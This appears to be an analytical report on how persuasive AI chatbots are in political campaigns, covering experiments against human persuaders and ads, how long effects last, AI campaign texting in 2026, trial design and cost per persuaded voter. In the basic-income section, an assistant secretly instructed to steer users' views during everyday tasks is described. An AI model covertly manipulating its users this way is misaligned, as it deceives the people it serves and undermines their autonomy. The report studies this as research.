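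The slower AI used the same kind of instructions, so its arguments were probably about as good, word for word, as those of a well-prepared champion debater. The full-speed AI did better because it could say much more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slower version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

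The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slower one. If the extra claims explain the whole gap, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points, because going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. But the researchers changed speed and length together and did not randomly assign the number of claims, so faster replies or longer explanations could explain part of the gap.

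Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A campaign therefore can't rely on voters' reactions to judge whether its chatbot's claims are accurate.

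Other evidence suggests that more facts may not always persuade better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that instructing models to use facts gave no overall advantage. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude models slightly more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, so a campaign should test its instructions on the model it intends to use. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, were more persuasive. These last two findings are only correlations, since a model may suggest an action to someone who already seems to agree.

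The slower AI's result is also weak evidence about doorstep conversations. People speak much faster than they type, so a canvasser at the door can make more claims per minute than one who is typing, and may also benefit from being there. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that recent studies found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

### Why earlier chatbots only matched advertisements

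Chen and colleagues had found that their first chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. In March 2025 they compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a more typical baseline, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, in an experiment with 5,267 participants. Across three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements raised the share of people supporting a policy by almost exactly the same amount. On the five-point attitude scale, the advertisements were ahead by 0.059 points. The chatbot did worst on transgender people's use of restrooms, where it raised support by 6.0 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 9.8.

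Five months later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* repeated the immigration test with the same 43-second advertisement and four newer models. This time the chatbots clearly outperformed the advertisement.

| Effect on support for in-state college tuition | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, share supporting | 20.3 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Advertisement, share supporting | 19.1 pp | 13.5 pp |
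| Chatbot, five-point scale | 0.476 | 0.569 |
| Advertisement, five-point scale | 0.510 | 0.415 |

Measured by the share of supporters, the chatbots did not improve, and their lead grew because the advertisement did worse. On the five-point scale, the chatbots gained 0.093 points and the advertisement lost 0.095, so each accounts for about half of the increase in the lead.

The advertisement was the same, so the difference must come from the participants, the timing or chance. The August participants already favoured the policy more before the experiment. If that made them harder to persuade, an unchanged effect of 20.3 points could hide an improvement in the chatbots. Comparing the chatbots with the advertisement within each survey avoids this problem, and by that measure the chatbots' lead rose from about 1 point to about 7.

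The second issue, the minimum wage, provides weaker evidence. A technical fault replaced the August advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the March result and reweighted it to match the August participants. The reweighting reduced the advertisement's effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect in August was 13.6 points, only 1.1 points higher than in March. About half of their 7.7-point lead over the advertisement therefore comes from the reweighting.

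Both the models and their instructions changed between experiments. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues limited each reply to 60 words and told the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. The March instructions were similar, and the chatbot typically wrote 281 words over five messages, or about 56 per message. In August, the chatbots had instructions either simply to persuade or to use facts, and they typically wrote 614 words per conversation.

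The earlier chatbots thus worked under much the same limit as the slowed-down AI in the contest with debaters, which wrote about 55 words per message. Shorter, slower replies reduced that AI's effect by 4.2 points out of roughly 14. Longer replies could therefore explain much of the improvement on the five-point scale even if the models had been no better. The choice of model also matters. In a further experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 11.8.

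The change from a tie to a 7-point lead does not measure how much models improved in five months. The advertisement's weaker result and the longer replies probably explain at least as much of the change as better models do. Nobody can say precisely how much each contributed, because no experiment has yet given an old and a new model the same instructions and compared both with the same advertisement.

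Even the August comparison gave the chatbots up to 500 seconds of each participant's time, compared with 43 for the advertisement. A campaign could show its advertisement several times in eight minutes, and a voter can watch it without typing anything.

### Automated deep canvassing

Chen and colleagues had based their early instructions partly on training materials for deep canvassing. In this method, a canvasser holds a long, non-judgemental conversation, asks about the voter's own experiences and often tells a story about someone affected by the issue. Deep canvassing can have lasting effects on attitudes, but Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, point out that these conversations are hard to scale because they need skilled people. A chatbot that did the job half as well could still be useful to a campaign with only three trained canvassers.

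In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to discuss either immigration or smartphones with a language model. The immigration conversations reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 SD. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale. The effects were small, and the experiment did not include human canvassers.

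*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler system, a social media chatbot that recognised what a person was talking about and sent a relevant prewritten message. The chatbot appeared to reduce prejudice against transgender people. This result is less certain because participants dropped out of the groups at different rates, and the range of estimates that allows for this includes zero effect.

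The studies disagree about whether deep canvassing works well for models. In the 19-model study, telling a model to use it worked significantly worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. In the contest with human experts, conversations that relied on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. By contrast, Costello and colleagues found that exchanges of personal stories predicted changes in attitude, while purely informational exchanges did not. Stories may work better on feelings about a group of people than on opinions about tax or transport, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

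### Petitions and donations

Campaigns ultimately want people to do something, such as vote, volunteer or give money. In their two experiments on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues counted participants as having signed a real petition only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with control groups that talked to AI about something non-political. No group talked to a human campaigner.

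In the second experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points). The figure was 21.2 points when the model helped people plan how they would act, and 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore need one set of instructions for persuading opponents and another for mobilising supporters. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and neither experiment measured turnout.

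Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts included a donation test, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK as the human baseline. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with control conversations, the canvassers raised £6.60 more per 100 participants and the AI raised £21.30 more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was £14.70 per 100 participants, with an interval from £11.30 to £18.10.

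The AI's lead came partly from a higher share of people giving (6 percentage points more) and partly from larger gifts. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments, while the canvassers were typing instead of speaking. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than money from their own bank accounts. The result makes it plausible that a chatbot could outperform a paid fundraiser in text messages, but it is a poor guide to how much a political donor would give.

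### How long the effects last

A change of opinion in January does little for a campaign if it disappears by November. The table shows how much of the original effect remained in four follow-up surveys.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | AI's effect remaining | Human effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, American candidates | One month | About a third | Not tested |
| 19-model study, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% | Not tested |
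| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | 57% | 56% |
| Contest with human experts, British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% | 5% |

The last row has the only evidence on effects after more than a few weeks. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

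The effects of the AI's arguments lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. That counts against the idea that people agreed with the AI only because its long, fast messages left them no time to think of objections. But the timing of a conversation may matter more than whether the voter talks to an AI or a person. Going by these surveys, a mediocre conversation two weeks before an election could have a larger effect on voting day than an excellent one the previous winter. None of these studies tested whether talking to the same voter several times would make the effect last.

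The donation effect was even less durable. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation, whether with AI or a canvasser.

### Paid and attentive participants

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that participants had agreed to take part and were paid, but the researchers can partly answer it. In the 19-model study, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic payment, but the average conversation lasted seven. In the contest with human experts, AI's lead also appeared in participants' first session, before they had practiced such conversations, and it was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues add that it is hard to explain an effect lasting for months as the result of careless answers or a wish to please the researchers.

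These are good reasons to believe that the conversations really changed opinions, but much weaker reasons to expect voters to hold them unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to get outside a survey. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that their paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people who came to it through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Nature Asia notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, that knowledge might lead many voters to end the conversation.

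Payment should matter less for the comparison between AI and people, because the participants who talked to people were paid too. But AI's lead over the best human persuaders depended on participants reading about 1,900 words from the AI in a typical conversation, which had between six and seven replies at 294 words each. A voter who gets a text while cooking dinner is unlikely to read that much, so a campaign would probably have to keep its chatbot's messages short. With short, slow messages, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, but its effect was still about twice that of the random online workers, the closest match to a local campaign's volunteers.

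## Testing whether the effects survive outside the laboratory

A message that works on paid participants may do nothing once people are free to ignore it. During the 2024 presidential election, Thad Kousser and colleagues ran a field experiment on a public information campaign meant to raise conservative Texans' trust in elections. Similar messages had produced large effects in recent survey experiments, but according to AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, or change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote.

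The effects of AI persuasion could shrink in the same way. The best field evidence concerns a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Far less evidence exists on chatbots that text voters for campaigns, although dozens of American campaigns used them in 2026.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

For their experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100, even though the study paid participants. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by using it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and it did not argue about basic income. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences so that the new one would feel familiar.

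The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two assistants for eight weeks. Of these, 1,422 had the assistant that quietly argued against their view of basic income, and 1,738 had an ordinary one. At the end, 632 of those with the ordinary assistant had the single open conversation.

The persuasive assistant's hidden instruction was deliberately mild. The assistant was to mention basic income only when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and then at most once, in passing, with a sentence or two for or against it. A user who asked how to budget after losing a job might get useful advice, followed by a remark that some people favour a regular payment to everyone.

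The quiet persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation. The smaller effect was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that one was building up.

### Assignment and exposure

The 0.034 SD is an assignment effect, averaged over everyone given the persuasive assistant, including the 40% who never saw it mention basic income. Leaving out that 40% would make the comparison unreliable, because people who talk to a chatbot about money and jobs may differ from people who ask it for recipes, and might have changed their views anyway.

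Researchers can still estimate the effect on people who actually received the message:

effect on those exposed = assignment effect ÷ increase in exposure caused by assignment

Among people who completed the final survey, assignment raised the share who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this increase gives 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The earlier figure of 0.057 SD comes from dividing by the 60% who saw any mention of basic income, and it is rougher because some of those mentions did not argue the assigned side.

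The division is valid only if assignment affects people's views solely through the persuasive conversations and doesn't make anyone less likely to have one. Both assumptions are plausible here, though the first fails badly for text messages.

A campaign deciding whether to pay for a programme should use the assignment effect, because the campaign has to pay for contacting everyone on the list. The effect on the people exposed is more useful for finding out what went wrong. In this experiment, incomplete exposure halved the effect, but even the people who heard the argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

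### Why exposure had so little effect

Both models on the platform could persuade people. In a separate test on paid participants, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The quiet style of instruction also worked when the subject was certain to come up. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

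The main difference seems to have been the amount of persuasion. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. When it did, the sentences naming the policy typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

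Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before it, the assignment effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the average. This is only weak evidence of fading, because those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Participants noticed even this restrained effort. On five-point scales, those with the persuasive assistant scored about 0.13 points higher on whether they thought it was trying to persuade them, and about 0.14 points lower on whether they wanted to keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the study, but they were being paid to use it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people at first and then lose users.

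Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But a determined company might get larger effects by training its model to persuade, instead of only changing its instructions, or by having it raise the subject more often. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

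### A chatbot company is not a campaign

The experiment tests what a company could achieve by secretly steering people who already use its chatbot. A council candidate has a list of phone numbers rather than existing users, and perhaps a week before the election. Her messages openly take a side. She also wants people to vote for her, whereas the experiment measured changes in their views on an economic policy.

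The result therefore gives no direct estimate of the field discount for campaign messages. Measuring that discount would require using the same message in both settings, but here one group got passing remarks while the other got a whole conversation. The experiment also had no human baseline, so it can't show uplift.

It does suggest that campaigns can't count on voters to raise politics with a chatbot, and usually have to start the conversation themselves. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Velez and colleagues cite similar figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

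### Text messages before AI

Campaigns were texting voters on a large scale well before language models could reply. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes the largest published experiment, which covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states during the 2018 midterms. Katherine Haenschen and her colleagues worked with Vote.org, a non-profit that encourages voting. They randomly assigned people to receive texts or no texts, then checked public records to see who had voted. Texting raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 400 people texted.

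In the experiment, messages urging people to vote early increased early voting but did not change overall turnout. A campaign that counted only early votes would have wrongly concluded that the messages raised turnout.

Smaller tests point in the same direction. In *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results*, Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues report on texts that a civic organisation sent to people who had not asked to hear from it. Texts about polling places raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points and produced 1,473 extra votes, at $128 per vote. Registration may be a little easier to influence than turnout. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw sent inactive voters in Ohio a single text, and 5% of them updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who received nothing.

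The audience matters as well as the medium. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports a randomised trial of letters to voters in a race much like one where a group later used AI texting. Letters with a social message raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points among people whose turnout was otherwise 33%. Political letters, sent to a group with 69% turnout, had an estimated effect of 0.1 points, which is too small to interpret. The two sets of letters also differed in content, but Vote Forward notes that effects are usually smaller among groups that already vote at high rates.

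Cheap contact can also have no effect. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* summarises a field experiment in which recorded calls, at about five cents each, changed neither turnout nor vote choice. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expects AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. An agent that can answer questions might do better than a recording, but only with people who pick up and stay on the line.

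### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

No published randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the effect of AI texting or calling on turnout or votes, but the practice has spread. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that Convos, one of the companies that sell it, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one user, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel heard.

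The campaign first gives the system approved material, such as the candidate's biography, policies and events, then sends a short text to its contact list. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends this first message, and that the model takes over only if the recipient replies. Convos says its assistant answers within 30 seconds and in any language.

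The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. The group Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million voters identified as undecided received texts. One message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. The group said over 10,000 people responded, and Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place over less than three weeks.

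Taylor won by a large margin. That doesn't show whether the texts helped, because she might have won by the same margin without them.

### Why a reply rate is not an effect

Ten thousand conversations is about 0.9% of the number of people texted. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, but also that it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of messages. Both statements may be true if some voters received several messages, or if the company doesn't count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation. A campaign comparing vendors should ask each one what it counts as a reply and whether its response rate is a percentage of people or of messages.

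Even a precise reply rate doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The people most likely to answer a political text are probably unusually interested in politics. Some have already decided to vote for the candidate, and others want to argue. To learn what effect the conversations had, the campaign needs to know how similar people voted when they had no such conversation.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect in Wisconsin might have been. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, conversations with AI raised support for a presidential candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. If each of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had raised a voter's chance of voting for Taylor by 3 percentage points, she would have gained 300 votes, or about one for every 3,700 people texted. Voters knew much less about Taylor than about Donald Trump, so the effect could have been larger.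 An increase of 10 percentage points would have given her 1,000 votes.

The first text may have mattered about as much as the conversations. If it raised turnout by 0.25 points, as in 2018, it brought out 2,750 extra voters, almost none of whom replied. These undecided voters would have split between the candidates, so if 55% chose Taylor, her lead grew by only 275 votes. This gain isn't part of the uplift from AI, because an ordinary texting programme would have produced it too.

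A campaign can't estimate the effect of a conversation by dividing its assignment effect by its reply rate. If texting raised turnout by 0.25 points and 1% of people replied, the division would imply that conversations raised turnout by 25 points among those who replied. That calculation is valid only if the programme affects people solely through conversations, but people can read a text and vote without replying.

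The uplift also depends on who would otherwise have answered the messages. If each conversation takes a volunteer five minutes, 10,000 of them take 833 hours, or about 28 volunteers working ten hours a week for three weeks. A group with that many volunteers gains only the difference in votes between using the model's replies and using theirs, while a group that would have left the messages unanswered gains the full 300 votes.

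Companies selling these systems stress the second situation. Carroll, who runs Convos, argues in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that even a small percentage of replies can mean thousands of messages in a short time, and that campaigns have put too little effort into answering them. The point is reasonable despite his commercial interest. Subtext (2026), which launched a rival product in June, promises that campaigns will never lose an engagement or a donation because of a delayed response. Neither argument includes a measured effect on votes.

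Campaigns may also learn from the replies. Tom Carroll told Deseret News that Convos gives campaigns details of the most common questions and frustrations. If hundreds of people ask about the same bus cut, it would make sense for a candidate to prepare an answer. But the 1% who reply don't represent the other 99% well, so a campaign shouldn't treat their questions as a poll.

The low reply rate limits the value of a better model. A model that persuaded twice as well would add 300 votes to the first Wisconsin estimate. A first message that doubled the number of conversations would add just as many, if the extra people were equally persuadable. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments showed AI beating canvassers and debaters in typed conversations, argue that reach can matter more than skill because exposure varies much more across digital content than the persuasiveness of each exposure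 does.

### How voters judge AI outreach

Voters who never reply to a campaign's chatbot can still form an opinion of the campaign for using one. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey experiment on these opinions with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants read about a campaign that wanted to contact them on an issue they considered very important. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. Random assignment to the four combinations separated the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of the stated purpose.

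People in both countries found AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions than human outreach. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. People had the same five negative reactions to openly persuasive outreach, whether it came from a person or an AI.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked whether people would be willing to take part in the conversation, but did not find the same consistent penalty for AI. That may be because few people want such a conversation with anyone. The result is also consistent with a claim by Convos' co-founder Andrew Missey, in Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting with AI. Missey called this evidence anecdotal,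 and his company sells the AI agent.

People can disapprove of a message and still be persuaded by it. In the basic-income experiment, participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than a conversation about autumn on perceived intent to persuade, but it still changed their attitudes. Gallegos and colleagues likewise found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them significantly less persuasive. But in both cases people had already agreed to read the message.

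The harm to a campaign may instead come from people who read the first text and don't reply. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in that first message, so everyone on the list sees the disclosure. If one in every 1,000 people texted had decided not to vote for Taylor because of it, she would have lost 1,100 votes, more than the conversations gained her in either estimate above. The loss could easily be zero, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a described encounter, not votes. A trial that followed only the people who replied would miss any such loss.

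Some people in the texting business share the public's doubts. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win serves progressive campaigns, told NPR that a chatbot might give false information, or that someone might goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Josh Justice of Peerly, another texting company, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Both run companies that compete with the new products. The errors Rifkin describes are rare, so they would barely change the average effect on turnout, but they could still lose a candidate an election.

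### A trial that a campaign could run

A campaign or party could settle much of this by randomly assigning voters with a mobile number on file to AI texting, human texting or no contact. People in the same household should go into the same group, since they may show each other their messages. Both texting groups should get the same first message, apart from any disclosure the law requires, at the same time. The human texters should be the volunteers the campaign would actually use, with their usual prepared answers.

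After the election, the campaign looks up who voted. It compares the whole of each group, including wrong numbers and people who never replied:

effect of AI texting = turnout in the AI group − turnout in the no-contact group

uplift from AI = turnout in the AI group − turnout in the human-texting group

Public records show whether someone voted but not for whom, so the campaign also needs a survey. The survey should go to a random sample from every group, and the invitation should not mention the texts or come from the campaign. If far more people answer in one group than in another, the comparison is unreliable, because those who didn't answer may have voted differently.

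These tests are difficult because they require so many voters. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula, with an assumed turnout of 40% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For support on a 0–100 scale, it assumes a standard deviation of 30 points and no earlier answer to adjust for.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Texting and no contact, turnout | 0.25 pp | 600,000 |
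| AI and human texting, turnout | 0.1 pp | 3.8 million |
| AI and human replies, support for the candidate | 5 points | 560 survey answers |
| AI and human replies, support for the candidate | 2 points | 3,500 survey answers |

Defend Our Courts could have come close to the first row. Dividing its 1.1 million voters into three equal groups would have put about 367,000 in each, enough to detect a turnout effect as small as 0.32 points. If past voting explained 30% of the variation in turnout, adjusting for it would have lowered that threshold to 0.27 points. But no state campaign could reliably detect a difference of 0.1 points between AI and human texting.

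Surveying the whole list wouldn't solve the problem, because the average effect would be too small to detect. If 1% of people reply and each conversation changes the chance of voting for the candidate by 3 percentage points, the average effect over everyone texted is 0.03 points. With 10,000 answers per group, the smallest difference in vote choice the survey could detect is about 2 points.

The last two rows of the table are much more practical because they compare only people who reply. The campaign sends everyone in the texting groups the same first message, which might say that either a volunteer or an AI assistant will answer questions, if state law allows that wording. A computer has already assigned each number to one of the two, but the assignment has no effect until the voter writes back. Since both groups have had the same experience up to that point, the same kinds of people should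 reply in each, and the campaign can fairly compare them.

If 20% of repliers later answer the survey, detecting a 5-point difference requires about 5,600 repliers in total. At Wisconsin's reply rate, the group would need to text about 620,000 people, well under the number it actually texted. AI's lead over elite debaters in typed conversations is close to 5 points, but it may be smaller when voters are on their phones and stop after two messages. The trial would show whether the lead stays that large, but it could easily miss a lead of 1 or 2 points.

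This comparison leaves out any effect of the first message on people who don't reply, so the campaign should keep the no-contact group as well. To find out whether mentioning AI puts voters off, it could send part of the list a first message from a volunteer that doesn't mention AI, and have only volunteers answer the replies.

Campaigns may be reluctant to leave a third of their list uncontacted before an election. In the Wisconsin example, with the same assumptions as before, not texting 367,000 people would have reduced turnout by about 900 voters and Taylor's lead by about 90 votes. She won easily, so losing those votes would have mattered little, and the campaign would have learned whether the programme worked. A council candidate with 8,000 voters has too few for a useful trial of her own, but a company that serves 50 campaigns could run the same trial in all of them and combine the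 results.

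## Calculating the cost per persuaded voter

A council candidate with $1,000 left in October could show a video advertisement to 20,000 people or pay for about 400 chatbot conversations, going by prices that Chen and colleagues collected in early 2025. To choose between them, she needs to know the cost per persuaded voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ (effect in a survey experiment × field discount)

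Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with an advertisement. The chatbot is cheaper only because they assumed that an advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the laboratory and a conversation loses none. If both lose the same share, the advertisement is far cheaper.

### The original estimate

Political practitioners told Chen and colleagues that YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip had cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. In their first experiment, the teacher's video raised support for the immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. They assumed that 1% of this effect would remain in a real campaign, so that one view in 2,000 persuades somebody:

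$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

Google's own price estimate was much lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. Using it would reduce the $100 to between $5 and $16.

The chatbot's effect after five weeks was also about 5 points, but people had to agree to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting them: unpaid ads on Meta's platforms, similar ads offering a $1 gift card, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The model itself cost about 5 cents per conversation.

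| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation, including the model | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, unpaid | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta, $1 gift card | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Estimated from its prices | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The study's 2026 journal version reaches almost the same result. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports its range as $48 to $75, still compared with $100 for traditional methods.

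Many people who opened the chat from Meta typed little or nothing. The advertisements without a gift card reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything. With the gift card, 59% of those who opened the chat said nothing, and at least 66 of the 168 cards went to people who typed nothing. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who made at least one statement. Counting only people who made at least two raises the cost per persuaded voter in the gift-card test from $53 to $73. Participants in the original experiment typically made four, so the 5-point effect is probably too high for the people recruited on Meta.

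The estimate also concerns opinions about a policy, although Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per vote. Votes for a candidate are harder to change. In the experiments about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, a conversation raised support by 3 points. If a third of that remains after a month, each persuaded voter costs $239 to $368, even if the effect is as large outside the laboratory as in it. Changing votes for a candidate would also raise the cost per persuaded voter for advertisements, perhaps by more. David Rand, who worked on those experiments, told Scientific American that he would expect a substantially smaller effect from campaign advertisements.

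### Using the same discount for both

The 1% figure comes from a survey in which Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain one day after people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This is a reasonable way to avoid exaggerating the effect of advertisements, but it biases a comparison if the alternative's effect is not discounted at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

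The table applies each discount to both methods.

| Share of the effect that remains | Advertisement | Chatbot at $2.39 | Chatbot at $3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 | $123 |
| 14% | $7.14 | $341 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

In every row, the cheapest chatbot conversation costs about 48 times as much as the advertisement. Both have the same effect, so the ratio depends only on the cost of reaching someone, which is 5 cents for the advertisement and $2.39 for the chatbot.

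The chatbot costs less per persuaded voter only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its effect as the advertisement does. Even if the chatbot keeps all of its effect, it is cheaper only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2%. That is possible, since Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had almost no average effect in general elections. But 2% is near the bottom of the experts' range. At their median, a chatbot that keeps all of its effect still costs almost seven times as much per persuaded voter as the advertisement.

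The $7 figure also shouldn't be taken too literally. It may be realistic for the first showing of a good advertisement about an unfamiliar policy, but not for an entire presidential campaign. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle. At $7.14 each, that spending would have persuaded 266 million people, slightly more than the number of adults in the United States. Much of the money went to showing advertisements repeatedly to the same people, raising donations or promoting candidates whom voters already knew well.

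This uncertainty affects every estimate that converts money into votes. In the email example at the start, the $1,900 saved would persuade 266 voters at $7.14 each, instead of 19.

### How much of a conversation's effect remains

The effect of a conversation should probably be discounted less than that of an advertisement, which loses some of its effect because people look at their phones while it plays. The $2.39 or $3.68 that a campaign pays per conversation already includes the cost of inviting people who ignored the invitation, and someone who types a reply is at least somewhat attentive.

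There is even less reason to discount the experiment's results for a campaign that recruits on Prolific. It would pay the same kind of people to have the same conversation, so its results should be similar, provided those people are voters it wants to reach.

The discount should be larger for people recruited elsewhere, and Velez and colleagues' experiment on basic income gives a rough idea of how much larger. Depending on the model, one open conversation had 44% to 64% as much effect on registered voters recruited by email as on participants from Prolific, though the two tests also differed in other ways. Both groups were paid, so unpaid voters might respond less.

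If half of a conversation's effect remains, the chatbot costs $96 to $147 per persuaded voter. This is close to the $100 that Chen and colleagues estimated for advertising, but far more than the $7 implied by the experts' median. At that cost, the chatbot would be cheaper than the advertisement only if the advertisement kept less than about 1% of its effect.

A chatbot might also attract the wrong people, as text messages can. Velez and colleagues note that the most politically engaged people, who are probably the most likely to bring up politics with a chatbot, tend to have views that are the hardest to change.

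### Whether better models close the gap

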